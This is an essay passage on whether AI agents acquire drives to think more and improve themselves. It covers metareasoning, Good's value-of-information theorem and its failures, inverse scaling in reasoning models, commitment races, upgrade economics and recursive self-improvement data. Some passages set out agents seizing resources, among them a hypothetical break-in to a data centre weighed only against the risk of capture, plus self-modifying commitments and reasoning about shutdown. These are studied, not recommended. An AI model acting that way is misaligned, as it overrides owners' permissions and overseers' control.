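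The simplest program contains no representation of why it stops. If c fell to 0.0001, the best fixed number of simulations would rise from one to 33, but the program would still run one. It therefore does a sensible amount of computation on its original machine, but has no tendency to do more when c falls or to seek more processors. The designer could replace it with a program better suited to the lower c, but then the designer would be responding to the change. Finding the best program can also be extremely hard, although the designer can do most of that work before the agent needs to act.

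### Learning what computations are worth

A program can also learn a rule from experience. The method in *Learning to select computations*, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation as

w₁ × VOI₁ + w₂ × VPI + w₃ × VPI_sub − w₄ × c.

VOI₁ is the expected improvement if the agent acts right after this computation, and VPI is the value of perfect information. VPI_sub is the value of perfect information about only what the computation concerns, such as the risk to one city. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, so the estimated benefit stays between VOI₁ and VPI.

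To find the weights, the method tries one set on many practice problems and records the average score after subtracting a penalty for computation. It then uses a statistical model of the results to choose a promising set to try next. With the final weights, the agent runs whichever computation has the highest estimated value and stops when no estimate is above zero.

The researchers tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the simplest, an agent could perform up to 29 computations before predicting which of two outcomes would occur, such as a share price rising or falling. It gained 1 for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one. The learned rule scored at most 5.19% below the best possible rule and, on average, about 20% above the myopic rule.

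The other tests were choosing among two to five options with unknown success rates and planning routes through the trees. The scores below are averages after costs, and the planning scores are divided by tree height.

| Rule | Choosing among options | Planning routes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Not calculated for the larger trees |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
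| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Think as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the two smaller tree sizes, the learned rule achieved 98.4% of the best possible score. The agent that always thought as much as it could did far worse than the others, though its average depends on the penalties the researchers chose for thinking. When they set the penalty, c, below about 0.0003 in the test with several options, the learned rule no longer had a clear advantage over that agent.

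The researchers also trained a deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning program, to choose computations in the test with several options. After more than 200,000 practice problems, it scored 0.58, less than the myopic rule. The successful method needed less than a fifth as much practice, but its designers had already specified which quantities it would use. Practice alone did not make up for the lack of that help, at least for this network and this amount of training.

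In a final test, the researchers counted the time that metareasoning takes. An emergency manager had 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, using simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. The penalty was 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffered heavy damage, so she should evacuate if the risk was above 5%. She started with an estimate of 10% for each city. One reassuring simulation would lower that to exactly 5% and a second to about 3.3%, so the first would have no value under the myopic rule.

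The program needed only a few thousandths of a second to choose each simulation. Even if it had needed 3.6 seconds, the manager would have lost at most one simulation in 24 hours. She made better decisions with the learned rule than by dividing her simulations equally among the cities, however long each simulation took. The researchers didn't count training time, because training could happen in advance and the manager could reuse the result.

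The learned rule responds when c changes, unlike a program that always runs one simulation. But it can choose only from a list of computations its designers provide. The researchers acknowledge that their method also assumes an exact model of the agent's own computational architecture. They suggest that future agents could learn that model themselves, and hope this kind of learning will eventually become a foundation for self-improving AI.

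### Where the drive would come from

A designer can give an agent a drive to think by including the value of computation in its program. The agent will then run more simulations when they require fewer resources. If the designer also gives it the option of renting a processor, it may rent one.

Training could produce a similar tendency without anyone planning it. For example, a language model that gets higher scores when it reasons for longer before answering might keep thinking where it doesn't help, while one penalized for long answers might stop too soon. Two models with the same goal could therefore differ in how much they think, depending on what their training rewarded. Gallow assumes that desires are random, but he accepts a related objection that a system trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary.

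An agent could also discover the value of more computation for itself, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect a sufficiently intelligent one to do. This is the best reply to the argument from intractability, because the agent wouldn't need to know the exact value. A student can see that a calculator is worth buying before an exam without solving the regress. Similarly, an agent that expects to gain between 5 and 15 units by renting a processor for 1 unit doesn't need to calculate further.

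The agent would still have to understand that it reasons, that some of its mistakes come from too little computation, and that it could get more of it. A program that represents only chess positions can't discover this, however good it is at chess. An agent with broad knowledge of the world, including computers and its own workings, might discover it even if its designers never meant it to.

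## Whether more thinking can make a decision worse

In nearly every example so far, a useless computation could do no harm beyond wasting resources. The argument that almost any goal favours more thought is persuasive largely because, if thinking does no other harm, an agent with an idle machine has no reason not to use it. The four views first disagree about whether thinking is harmless apart from the resources it uses. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information is harmless to an ideal agent, but his proof relies on conditions that a real agent may not meet.

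### Good's proof

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why people should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the view of probability Ayer was criticizing, each answer is correct relative to its evidence, so it isn't obvious why the bettor should use the second. Good replied that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using it.

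The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 to him in fine weather and −10 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of fine weather is 60%. The trip's expected value is 6 − 4 = 2, so he goes.

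Now suppose he can hear a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. The 2 he expects from the trip is the sum of two parts. Fine forecasts contribute 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4, and rainy forecasts contribute 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = −2. If he ignores the forecast, he makes the trip either way and expects 4 − 2 = 2. If he listens, he can stay at home after a rainy forecast, which replaces the −2 with 0, so he expects 4.

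The general proof works in the same way. Let g(k, j) be what option j contributes to the agent's expected utility in the cases where the result is k:

g(k, j) = Σ_i P(H_i) × P(result k | H_i) × u_ij,

where the H_i are the possible states of the world and u_ij is what option j is worth in state H_i. An agent that chooses now has to take the same option in all these cases, so it can expect max_j Σ_k g(k, j). Call its choice j*. An agent that learns first can choose separately for each result, and can expect Σ_k max_j g(k, j). For every result, the best option contributes at least as much as j* does. Adding up over the results,

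Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ Σ_k g(k, j*) = max_j Σ_k g(k, j).

The two sides are equal only if j* is still a best choice after every possible result. Otherwise the agent expects to gain.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the information is free, along with several other conditions that are easy to overlook because they usually hold. One is that finding something out leaves the agent with the same options, each worth the same as before. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He checks it by lighting it, so he learns that it was dry but can no longer use it.

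The agent also has to interpret the result correctly and know that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. The prisoner would do better to choose before that happens. Ulysses similarly expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were harmless, so he made sure in advance that he couldn't act on that belief.

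After drawing the right conclusion, an agent must still act on it according to the goal it had when it started thinking. Skyrms's counterexample is a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly and then picks the worst option. An agent whose goal changed while it was thinking would also violate this condition.

Learning can also make a decision worse when someone else's behaviour depends on whether the agent learns. In a case from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take without any evidence, and has put a dollar in that box. A bystander then offers the person a note that is 90% likely to name the box with the dollar. The person is sure to get the dollar if they ignore the note, but if they read it they will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

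Finally, the agent mustn't want ignorance for its own sake, as Bostrom's novel reader does. A commenter on the essay suggests that reading a novel when you know the ending is a different option from reading it fresh. That saves the theorem, but only by treating the case like the lit match, as one where learning changes the available options.

The theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it is evidence for, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Skyrms points out that an agent following this theory would refuse a free look inside, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and being such an agent is evidence that the closed box is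 empty. He argues that the theorem holds under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects. But in the case of the psychologist, an agent that follows causal decision theory still does better not to read the note.

### From observing to thinking

A forecast gives the photographer new information about the world, whereas a calculation only works out what follows from what the agent already knows. Standard probability theory assumes the agent already knows all these consequences, which Savage complained about. To apply Good's theorem to thinking, we first have to allow the agent to be uncertain about the results of calculations it hasn't finished, as Lipman did.

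Good did so with what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thought alone. A chess program might give a move a 60% chance of winning and raise that to 70% after searching further, although the board hasn't changed. In Liu's summary, Russell and Wefald's agent knows what its actions will lead to and is uncertain only about the utility of those outcomes. A chess program of this kind can compute exactly which position follows each move, and it uses further search as evidence of how good that position is.

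In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, a program assigns a probability to each mathematical statement. The probability works like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices change as the program proves more, and they have to be good enough that no trader using a fast method could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no fast method can detect a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price for each possible value of one of those digits should settle near 10 cents until the program has calculated it. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show how far to trust the probabilities on a given day.

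Skyrms shows that Good's theorem extends to pure thought under one condition, which he calls M. For any statement q,

P(q | the agent will end up giving q the probability x) = x.

If the agent learned only that further thought would lead it to give B an 80% chance of success, it should give B an 80% chance right away. An agent that meets this condition trusts the estimates it will have after thinking. The proof then works as before, with the possible final states of the agent's mind in place of the possible observations, whatever kind of thinking produced those states.

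Condition M rules out biased methods of thinking. For example, an agent can't plan to keep thinking until it feels optimistic and then trust the feeling. The result also has to be uncertain beforehand, because an agent that knows what it will conclude has, as Skyrms points out, already reached that conclusion and gains nothing by thinking more.

Even for an agent that meets the condition, the theorem doesn't justify thinking forever. If free information were always available and the agent could always postpone its decision, it might apply the theorem at every step, keep thinking and never act, much as the agent in the procrastination paradox never presses the button. An agent that never acts would have done better to choose at the start. Skyrms proposes evaluating a whole plan of deliberation, including the chance that it never produces a decision. A time limit would be enough to prevent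 endless postponement.

### A calculation that the agent trusts too much

Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and the agent's estimates are already correct. It then runs a free calculation of B's worth, which comes out at +3 or −3 with equal chance and has no connection with what B is really worth. An agent that takes the answer at face value will switch to B after a +3 and get 0, or keep A after a −3 and get 1. It can expect

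1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5,

which is half of what it would have got without calculating.

If this agent works out beforehand whether the calculation is worth running, it will conclude that it is. It expects to get 3 from B half the time and 1 from A the other half, for an average of 2, so it values the calculation at +1, although the true value is −0.5.

The calculation is unbiased, since +3 and −3 average to 0, which is B's real worth. The agent loses because it switches to B when the error is in B's favour and keeps A otherwise. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Considering more options makes the loss worse. If there were ten options like B, each with its own unreliable calculation, the agent would keep A only if all ten came out at −3, which happens about one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, it would give up A for an option worth 0.

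Repeating the calculation for a single option has the opposite effect. The average of two answers is above 1 only if both are +3, so the agent chooses wrongly a quarter of the time and its expected value is 0.75. If it averages 25 answers, it chooses wrongly about 5% of the time and its expected value is 0.95. The agent therefore does worse with a little thinking than with none, but a lot of thinking recovers most of the loss.

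A noisy calculation is not harmful if the agent gives the evidence it produces the right weight. The photographer gained from a forecast that was wrong one time in five. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that Good's result also holds for uncertain evidence, which changes how confident the agent is of something without making the agent certain.

Suppose the agent thinks B is worth about 0, with a variance of 1, and knows that the calculation's errors have a variance of 9. If both follow normal distributions, the agent should move its estimate only 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of the way towards the calculation's result. A result of +3 then raises its estimate of B to 0.3, and it keeps A. If the errors had a variance of only 1, it should move its estimate halfway, to 1.5, and switch to B. An agent that weights its results like this meets condition M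 and can't expect to lose by calculating.

### Language models that reason for longer

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers can vary the length of this reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), to see how it affects the answers. Longer reasoning usually improves them, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which it made answers worse.

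Some of their questions were extremely easy. A prompt might tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, then give up to five irrelevant passages, such as statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and then ask how many fruits it has. The answer was always two. With statements about probability, Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right when it reasoned little or not at all, but only about 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. With code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

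The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. They either told the model how much to reason, or let it decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Under the second method, the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek R1, fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer on questions with five statements about probability. But a model may write more because it is already confused, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. DeepSeek R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning under both methods, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm.

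The models' written reasoning suggests how thinking longer can lead to a worse answer. The models would get distracted by the irrelevant material, consider the simple answer, and then go back to the distraction. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which is often a good habit. OpenAI's o3 was less easily distracted, and when the distraction was code, its accuracy rose as the researchers told it to reason for longer. But o3 did poorly when they made the easy question look like a famous paradox, apparently because it took the familiar wording as a sign of difficulty.

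Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke errors. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed highly accurate when they reasoned for longer. The experiments show that extra reasoning can make answers worse, even ignoring the time and computation it uses. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently.

*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents used extra computation mainly to simulate possible actions before choosing one. Always doing this raised one small model's success rate from 49% to 97% on questions that required searching several documents. On Plancraft, a planning test, the same model succeeded 29.8% of the time without extra computation but 16.3% with a method that used a fixed budget of it. On a fact-checking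 test, another method used more than 16 times as many tokens as the basic agent and lowered the success rate from 37% to 32.2%.

An agent might try to avoid this by thinking longer only when it is unsure, but Li and colleagues found that this strategy is unreliable. On the fact-checking test, extra computation tended to help one model more when it was uncertain and another model less. They suggest that an agent may be uncertain because it has several good options, in which case comparing them is useful. It may also be uncertain because it lacks the information it needs, and then more thinking only elaborates on a bad starting point.

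They conclude that the usual guarantee fails for such agents. The guarantee is that a computation can't have negative value, before subtracting its cost, if the agent can discard a bad result. But when one model both proposes actions and judges them, as in the agent that trusts a +3, it has no separate way to recognize a bad result, and its judgement becomes its decision.

### Blaming the use of thinking

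Defenders of Good's theorem can reply that all these agents use their thinking badly. None meets condition M, so they are not exceptions to the theorem. If an agent knew that irrelevant passages could mislead it, it would put less weight on the conclusions it drew from them and would get the fruit question right however long it reasoned.

If that is correct, the harm should disappear when the agent learns to use its reasoning better, and there is some evidence that it does. In another of Gema and colleagues' tasks, models had to predict grades, and longer reasoning led them to rely on plausible but irrelevant features. A few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) covers models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and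 after a standard method of training, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. With an added penalty for overlong reasoning, accuracy peaked at 77.1%, with reasoning only about 35 to 40 tokens long.

Li and colleagues also trained a small program to decide when an agent should compute more, based on features such as the number of steps taken. It had the highest success rate of the methods they compared in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task. When they reversed its decisions on the document-search test, the success rate fell from 95.2% to 58.2%. But on Plancraft, the small model mentioned above reached only 23.3% with the program, compared with 29.8% with no extra computation, so the program had not learned to avoid computation that made results worse.

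The reply is right about the theorem but less reassuring about actual agents, because an agent can be bad at judging how far to trust its own reasoning and not notice. The agent with the noisy calculation, for example, was confident that it would gain 1. The reply also risks becoming true by definition if any thinking that does harm is called a misuse. Avoiding this requires saying in advance what good use would be and checking whether an agent is capable of it. Whether another hour of thought would help or harm a real agent therefore has to be judged from that agent's record on similar problems, and a proof can't settle it.

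This weakens the second premise of the argument for self-improvement, that better computation improves an agent's choices, if "better" means "longer". It also gives an agent a different reason to improve itself. The agent with the noisy calculation would gain 0.5 by learning to ignore the result, but nothing from a faster processor that let it calculate the worth of ten bad options instead of one.

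### When others know that an agent will think

An agent can also lose without making any mistake in its reasoning. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

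If the rival knows that the agent will go straight without thinking, the rival will swerve, because it gets 1 by swerving and 0 by crashing. The agent then gets 4. But if the rival knows that the agent will look at the situation and respond sensibly, the rival can throw its own steering wheel out of the window. The agent's sensible response is then to swerve, which gets it 1.

At that point thinking still helps the agent, which gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get in a crash. The agent loses because its rival could predict that it would think, which breaks Good's condition that nobody reacts to the agent's learning. The reply about faulty use therefore fails here, as it does for the shop assistant who is safer not knowing the combination of the safe.

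The agent could try to avoid this by committing first, but so could its rival. Suppose that two drivers who are both free to respond will both swerve, and that the agent can't see whether its rival has committed. If q is the probability that the rival has committed, the agent's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) from committing and 3(1 − q) + q from staying free to respond. Committing is better whenever q is below 1/2. So if each agent thinks the other probably hasn't committed, both will throw out their steering wheels and crash.

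Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that powerful AI systems might face this situation on a much larger scale. He calls agents that choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to give in and give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do, even though all of them would benefit from learning more first. In his example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then alter their own code to always punish bullying, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

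The outcome of such a race depends on who has learned about whom, which need not follow the order of events in time. An agent that works out a rival's commitment by thought alone then has a reason to give way. It could have stood firm if it had not thought about the rival, so extra thinking may put it at a disadvantage even if the two have never communicated.

Kokotajlo replies to the objection that intelligent systems would foresee the danger by arguing that they are under pressure to commit before they have had time to become wise. People are partly protected because they find it hard to make binding commitments. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't commit herself to doing it. A machine that can rewrite its own code might be able to make such a commitment. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious,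 and describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held.

A thinking agent could try to defend itself by adopting a policy of swerving for a rival that is still free to respond and going straight at one that has committed. A rival that knew this would get 0 by committing and 3 by not committing, so it would have no reason to commit, and the agent would also get 3. But the policy deters only rivals that learn of it in time. If a rival has already thrown out its steering wheel, the agent crashes, when it could have got 1 by swerving.

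A 2025 essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligent system could avoid simulating its rivals until it had made its own commitments. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thought the proposal might work, but only to keep a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

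## When an investment in better thinking repays its cost

An agent that can trust its own thinking may still have no reason to pay for better thinking, and this is the second point on which the four views divide. A computation is worth running if it improves the decision at hand by more than c. An agent pays for an upgrade, such as a faster processor or a better search routine, only once, and then uses it in every later decision. If the upgrade makes the agent better off by g per decision, and the agent has n decisions left, it should buy the upgrade when

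n × g > P,

where P is the price in the units of the agent's goal. The price includes the thinking it takes to find and test the upgrade, and whatever else the agent could have done with the same resources, as the resource balance principle requires. (The condition leaves aside the chance that the upgrade alters the agent's goal.)

### A model of one thinker

Suppose that t steps of thinking improve a decision by S(1 − e^(−kt)), where S (the stakes) is the most that thinking could add and k measures how fast the agent approaches that maximum. If k is 0.1, each step adds about a tenth of the improvement still available. If S is 100 and each step uses up 1 unit of value (c = 1), the 23rd step adds 1.05 and the 24th would add 0.95, so the agent stops after 23. It has improved the decision by 90 and used up 23, for a net gain of 67.

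In general, the agent should think for ln(Sk/c)/k steps, and its net gain is

S − (c/k) × (1 + ln(Sk/c)).

An upgrade that halves c leads the agent to think for 30 steps and gives it a net gain of 80. An upgrade that doubles k, so that each step achieves as much as two did before, gives it the same net gain after only 15 steps. The two upgrades are equally valuable because the net gain depends only on the ratio of c to k, but the agent thinks more after the first and less after the second. An agent driven to become a better thinker will therefore not necessarily think for longer.

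Either upgrade is worth about 13 per decision, so at a price of 500 it pays for itself after 39 decisions. The table shows what happens if the agent can keep halving c for 500 each time.

| Cost of a step | Steps of thinking | Net gain per decision | Added by the last halving | Decisions needed to repay 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 67.0 | | |
| 0.5 | 30 | 80.0 | 13.0 | 39 |
| 0.25 | 37 | 88.3 | 8.3 | 61 |
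| 0.125 | 44 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 101 |

The agent already gets 67 out of 100, so all possible upgrades together could add no more than 33. It should buy two halvings if it has 100 decisions left, seven if it has 1,000, and ten if it has 10,000. An agent with a long future therefore has reason to improve itself a good deal, but if every upgrade costs the same, it eventually reaches one that isn't worth buying.

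For a very poor thinker, the returns to better thinking can rise before they fall. If k is 0.005, even the first step of thinking adds less than 1, so the agent acts without thinking. Doubling k to 0.01 adds nothing, but a second doubling adds about 15 per decision and a third adds 25. An agent that valued each upgrade as though it were the last would never make the first. The myopic rule makes the same mistake with single steps of thinking.

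### What higher stakes do

It seems obvious that an agent with more at stake should invest more in better thinking. How much more depends on how fast the returns to thinking fall.

If S rises a hundredfold, to 10,000, the value of the first halving of c less than triples, from 13.0 to 36.1 per decision. Better thinking can add little because this agent already has a net gain of 9,921 out of a possible 10,000 after only 69 steps.

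Suppose instead that thinking yields S(1 − 1/t), so that the agent has to double its thinking to halve the remaining gap. With S at 100 and c at 1, the agent thinks for ten steps and has a net gain of 80. Halving c adds 5.9. With S at 10,000, it thinks for 100 steps, and halving c adds 58.6, ten times as much. This increase in S cuts the number of decisions needed to repay an upgrade priced at 500 from 86 to nine. In the first model, the same increase cuts it only from 39 to 14.

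The value of the upgrade grows with the logarithm of the stakes in the first model and with their square root in the second. Bostrom expects an agent that could shape the whole future to value cognitive enhancement very highly. Both models are consistent with that, but how highly the agent would value it differs between them and can't be determined from its ambitions alone.

High stakes can make a dangerous upgrade not worth getting, because an agent that is already doing very well has more to lose from a small risk than it could gain by thinking better. Suppose the agent has to break into a data centre to get the upgrade, with a 1% chance that the owners catch it and it achieves nothing in any of its decisions. In the first model with stakes of 100, the upgrade is still worthwhile, because 99% of 80 is more than the 67 the agent would get without it. With stakes of 10,000, the upgrade is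 not worthwhile, because 99% of 9,957 is about 9,857, which is less than the 9,921 the agent would get without it. The same is true in the second model at both levels of stakes.

### Goals that can be met, short lives and discounting

A goal that can be fully met limits both g and n. If an agent has already achieved 95% of what it could possibly want, all its future upgrades together can add at most the remaining 5%. It may also soon have nothing left to decide. An assistant organizing one conference, with 30 decisions like the one in the first model, would gain 391 from halving c, so it should refuse to pay 500 for that upgrade. If the upgrade were free, any gain would justify it, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. An agent that wants as many digits of π as possible always has more to do, so an upgrade at any fixed price eventually repays that price if the agent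 lasts long enough.

Many agents can't be sure how long they will keep running. If the assistant has a 5% chance of being switched off after each decision, it can expect to make 20 decisions and gain 261 from the upgrade, which is too little to repay its cost. If the chance is 1%, it can expect to make 100 decisions and gain 1,305. But being switched off early matters less to an agent that cares about a result and doesn't mind who brings it about, because n then includes the decisions of any successor that inherits both the upgrade and the goal.

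Discounting the future has the same mathematical effect as the risk of being switched off. Suppose the agent values a gain in each decision at δ times the same gain in the decision before. However long it lives, the upgrade is worth at most

g / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.99, the upgrade's total discounted gain is 1,305, and it repays its price after 49 decisions instead of the 39 needed without discounting. If δ is 0.97, the total gain is only 435. An agent that discounts by more than about 2.6% per decision should never pay 500 for this upgrade.

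Even a patient agent may do better to wait if the price of the investment is falling. Omohundro expects systems to improve themselves early so that they benefit for longer, and in the first model the agent does lose 13 each time it delays the investment by one decision. But if the price will fall from 500 to 450 before the next decision, the agent gains a net 37 by waiting.

### When one upgrade helps to find the next

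The table assumes that every halving of c takes the same investment, but an upgrade might help the agent find the next one. If the investment halves each time along with c, the agent recovers it after 39, 31, 26 and 22 decisions for the first four upgrades. Each upgrade adds less benefit than the one before, but the agent recovers the investment sooner, so it has no reason to stop. If the investment doubles each time instead, recovering it takes 122 decisions for the second upgrade and about 400 for the third, and most agents would soon stop upgrading.

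*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses "recursive gain" for the favourable case, in which an AI contributes to building the next version of itself, and that version needs less work to achieve another improvement of similar size. The paper's definition of recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue throughout a sequence of systems.

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as an open problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so their number doubled every two minutes. Had the average been just below 1, the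 reaction would have died away. The doubling took that long because some of the neutrons emerged only after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same average, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its software might reinvest its gains much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky set out three positions. In the first, improvement fizzles out because each gain takes exponentially more work than the last. If 1,000 units of work yield 6.9 units of improvement (the natural logarithm of 1,000), adding those 6.9 units to the original 1,000 raises the yield by less than 0.01. In the second, AI speeds up growth gradually, as new technology has done in the past, and each system contributes only a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

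The third position is that AI would improve explosively. An AI could use the benefits of science to do something equivalent to enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons, which people have never been able to do. Yudkowsky added that human evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took for the previous stage, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't become exponentially harder. He himself called that comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution may also be a poor guide to how much work engineers or an AI would need to find the next improvement.

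### An estimate of the threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the problem in terms that someone could measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. The loop they have in mind has three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces more capable AI. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

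return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

For the first term, they assume that training efficiency has tripled each year, so reaching a given standard takes a third as much computation as the year before. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the return to research is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests, and put the third term at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

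Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point on the index raises engineers' productivity by 9%. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, the index had risen by about 16 points, and engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Growth of 9% per point gives a fourfold increase over 16 points, while 15% would give more than a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the return per point has been rising, so the latest points may have added more than 9% each.

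The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If research effort still triples, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But AI companies have greatly increased the computing power they devote to coding agents, so total research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. In that case, the return would be lower and the threshold higher. In July, two of the economists wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

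Even a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the computing time, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more code, the company's progress came to depend on how fast people could review it. Better training methods may also work only at a larger scale, so that they add little until a company has more computing power.

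AI may also be making the easiest improvements first. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500 and spent mostly on ideas that failed. METR let each of six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimized version, but they contributed little.

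METR calls its figure very uncertain, but the figure illustrates how the upgrade condition works for a company. A 1% saving that costs $2,500 to find pays for itself only if the company would otherwise spend more than $250,000 on training. A company that planned to spend $100 million would save $1 million, provided the improvement also worked on much larger models. Research can therefore remain a good investment for such a company long after it has found the easy improvements.

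### Faster progress inside AI companies

The newest outside evidence is stronger than the September estimate suggested. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after about 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

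Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Still, METR doesn't sell AI models, and it saw the evidence before the redactions.

Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the better model scored less than about five points higher on the ECI. But these figures are self-reported and cover only people's own work. Research also depends on experiments that take time and computing power, which is probably one reason a twelvefold gain in staff productivity comes with only a twofold gain in progress.

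In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is roughly a doubling of the earlier rate of progress because of AI. She writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds is disputed. A company's progress can also speed up once and then stay at the higher rate, and a single year of faster progress isn't enough to tell this apart from acceleration that feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also holds computing power and staff fixed, whereas Anthropic's computing power was still growing. On the other hand, METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck.

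OpenAI's figures are less dramatic than Anthropic's. Its models have gained 16.4 ECI points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster. The comparison with Anthropic is rough because each company uses its own version of the index and a different starting date.

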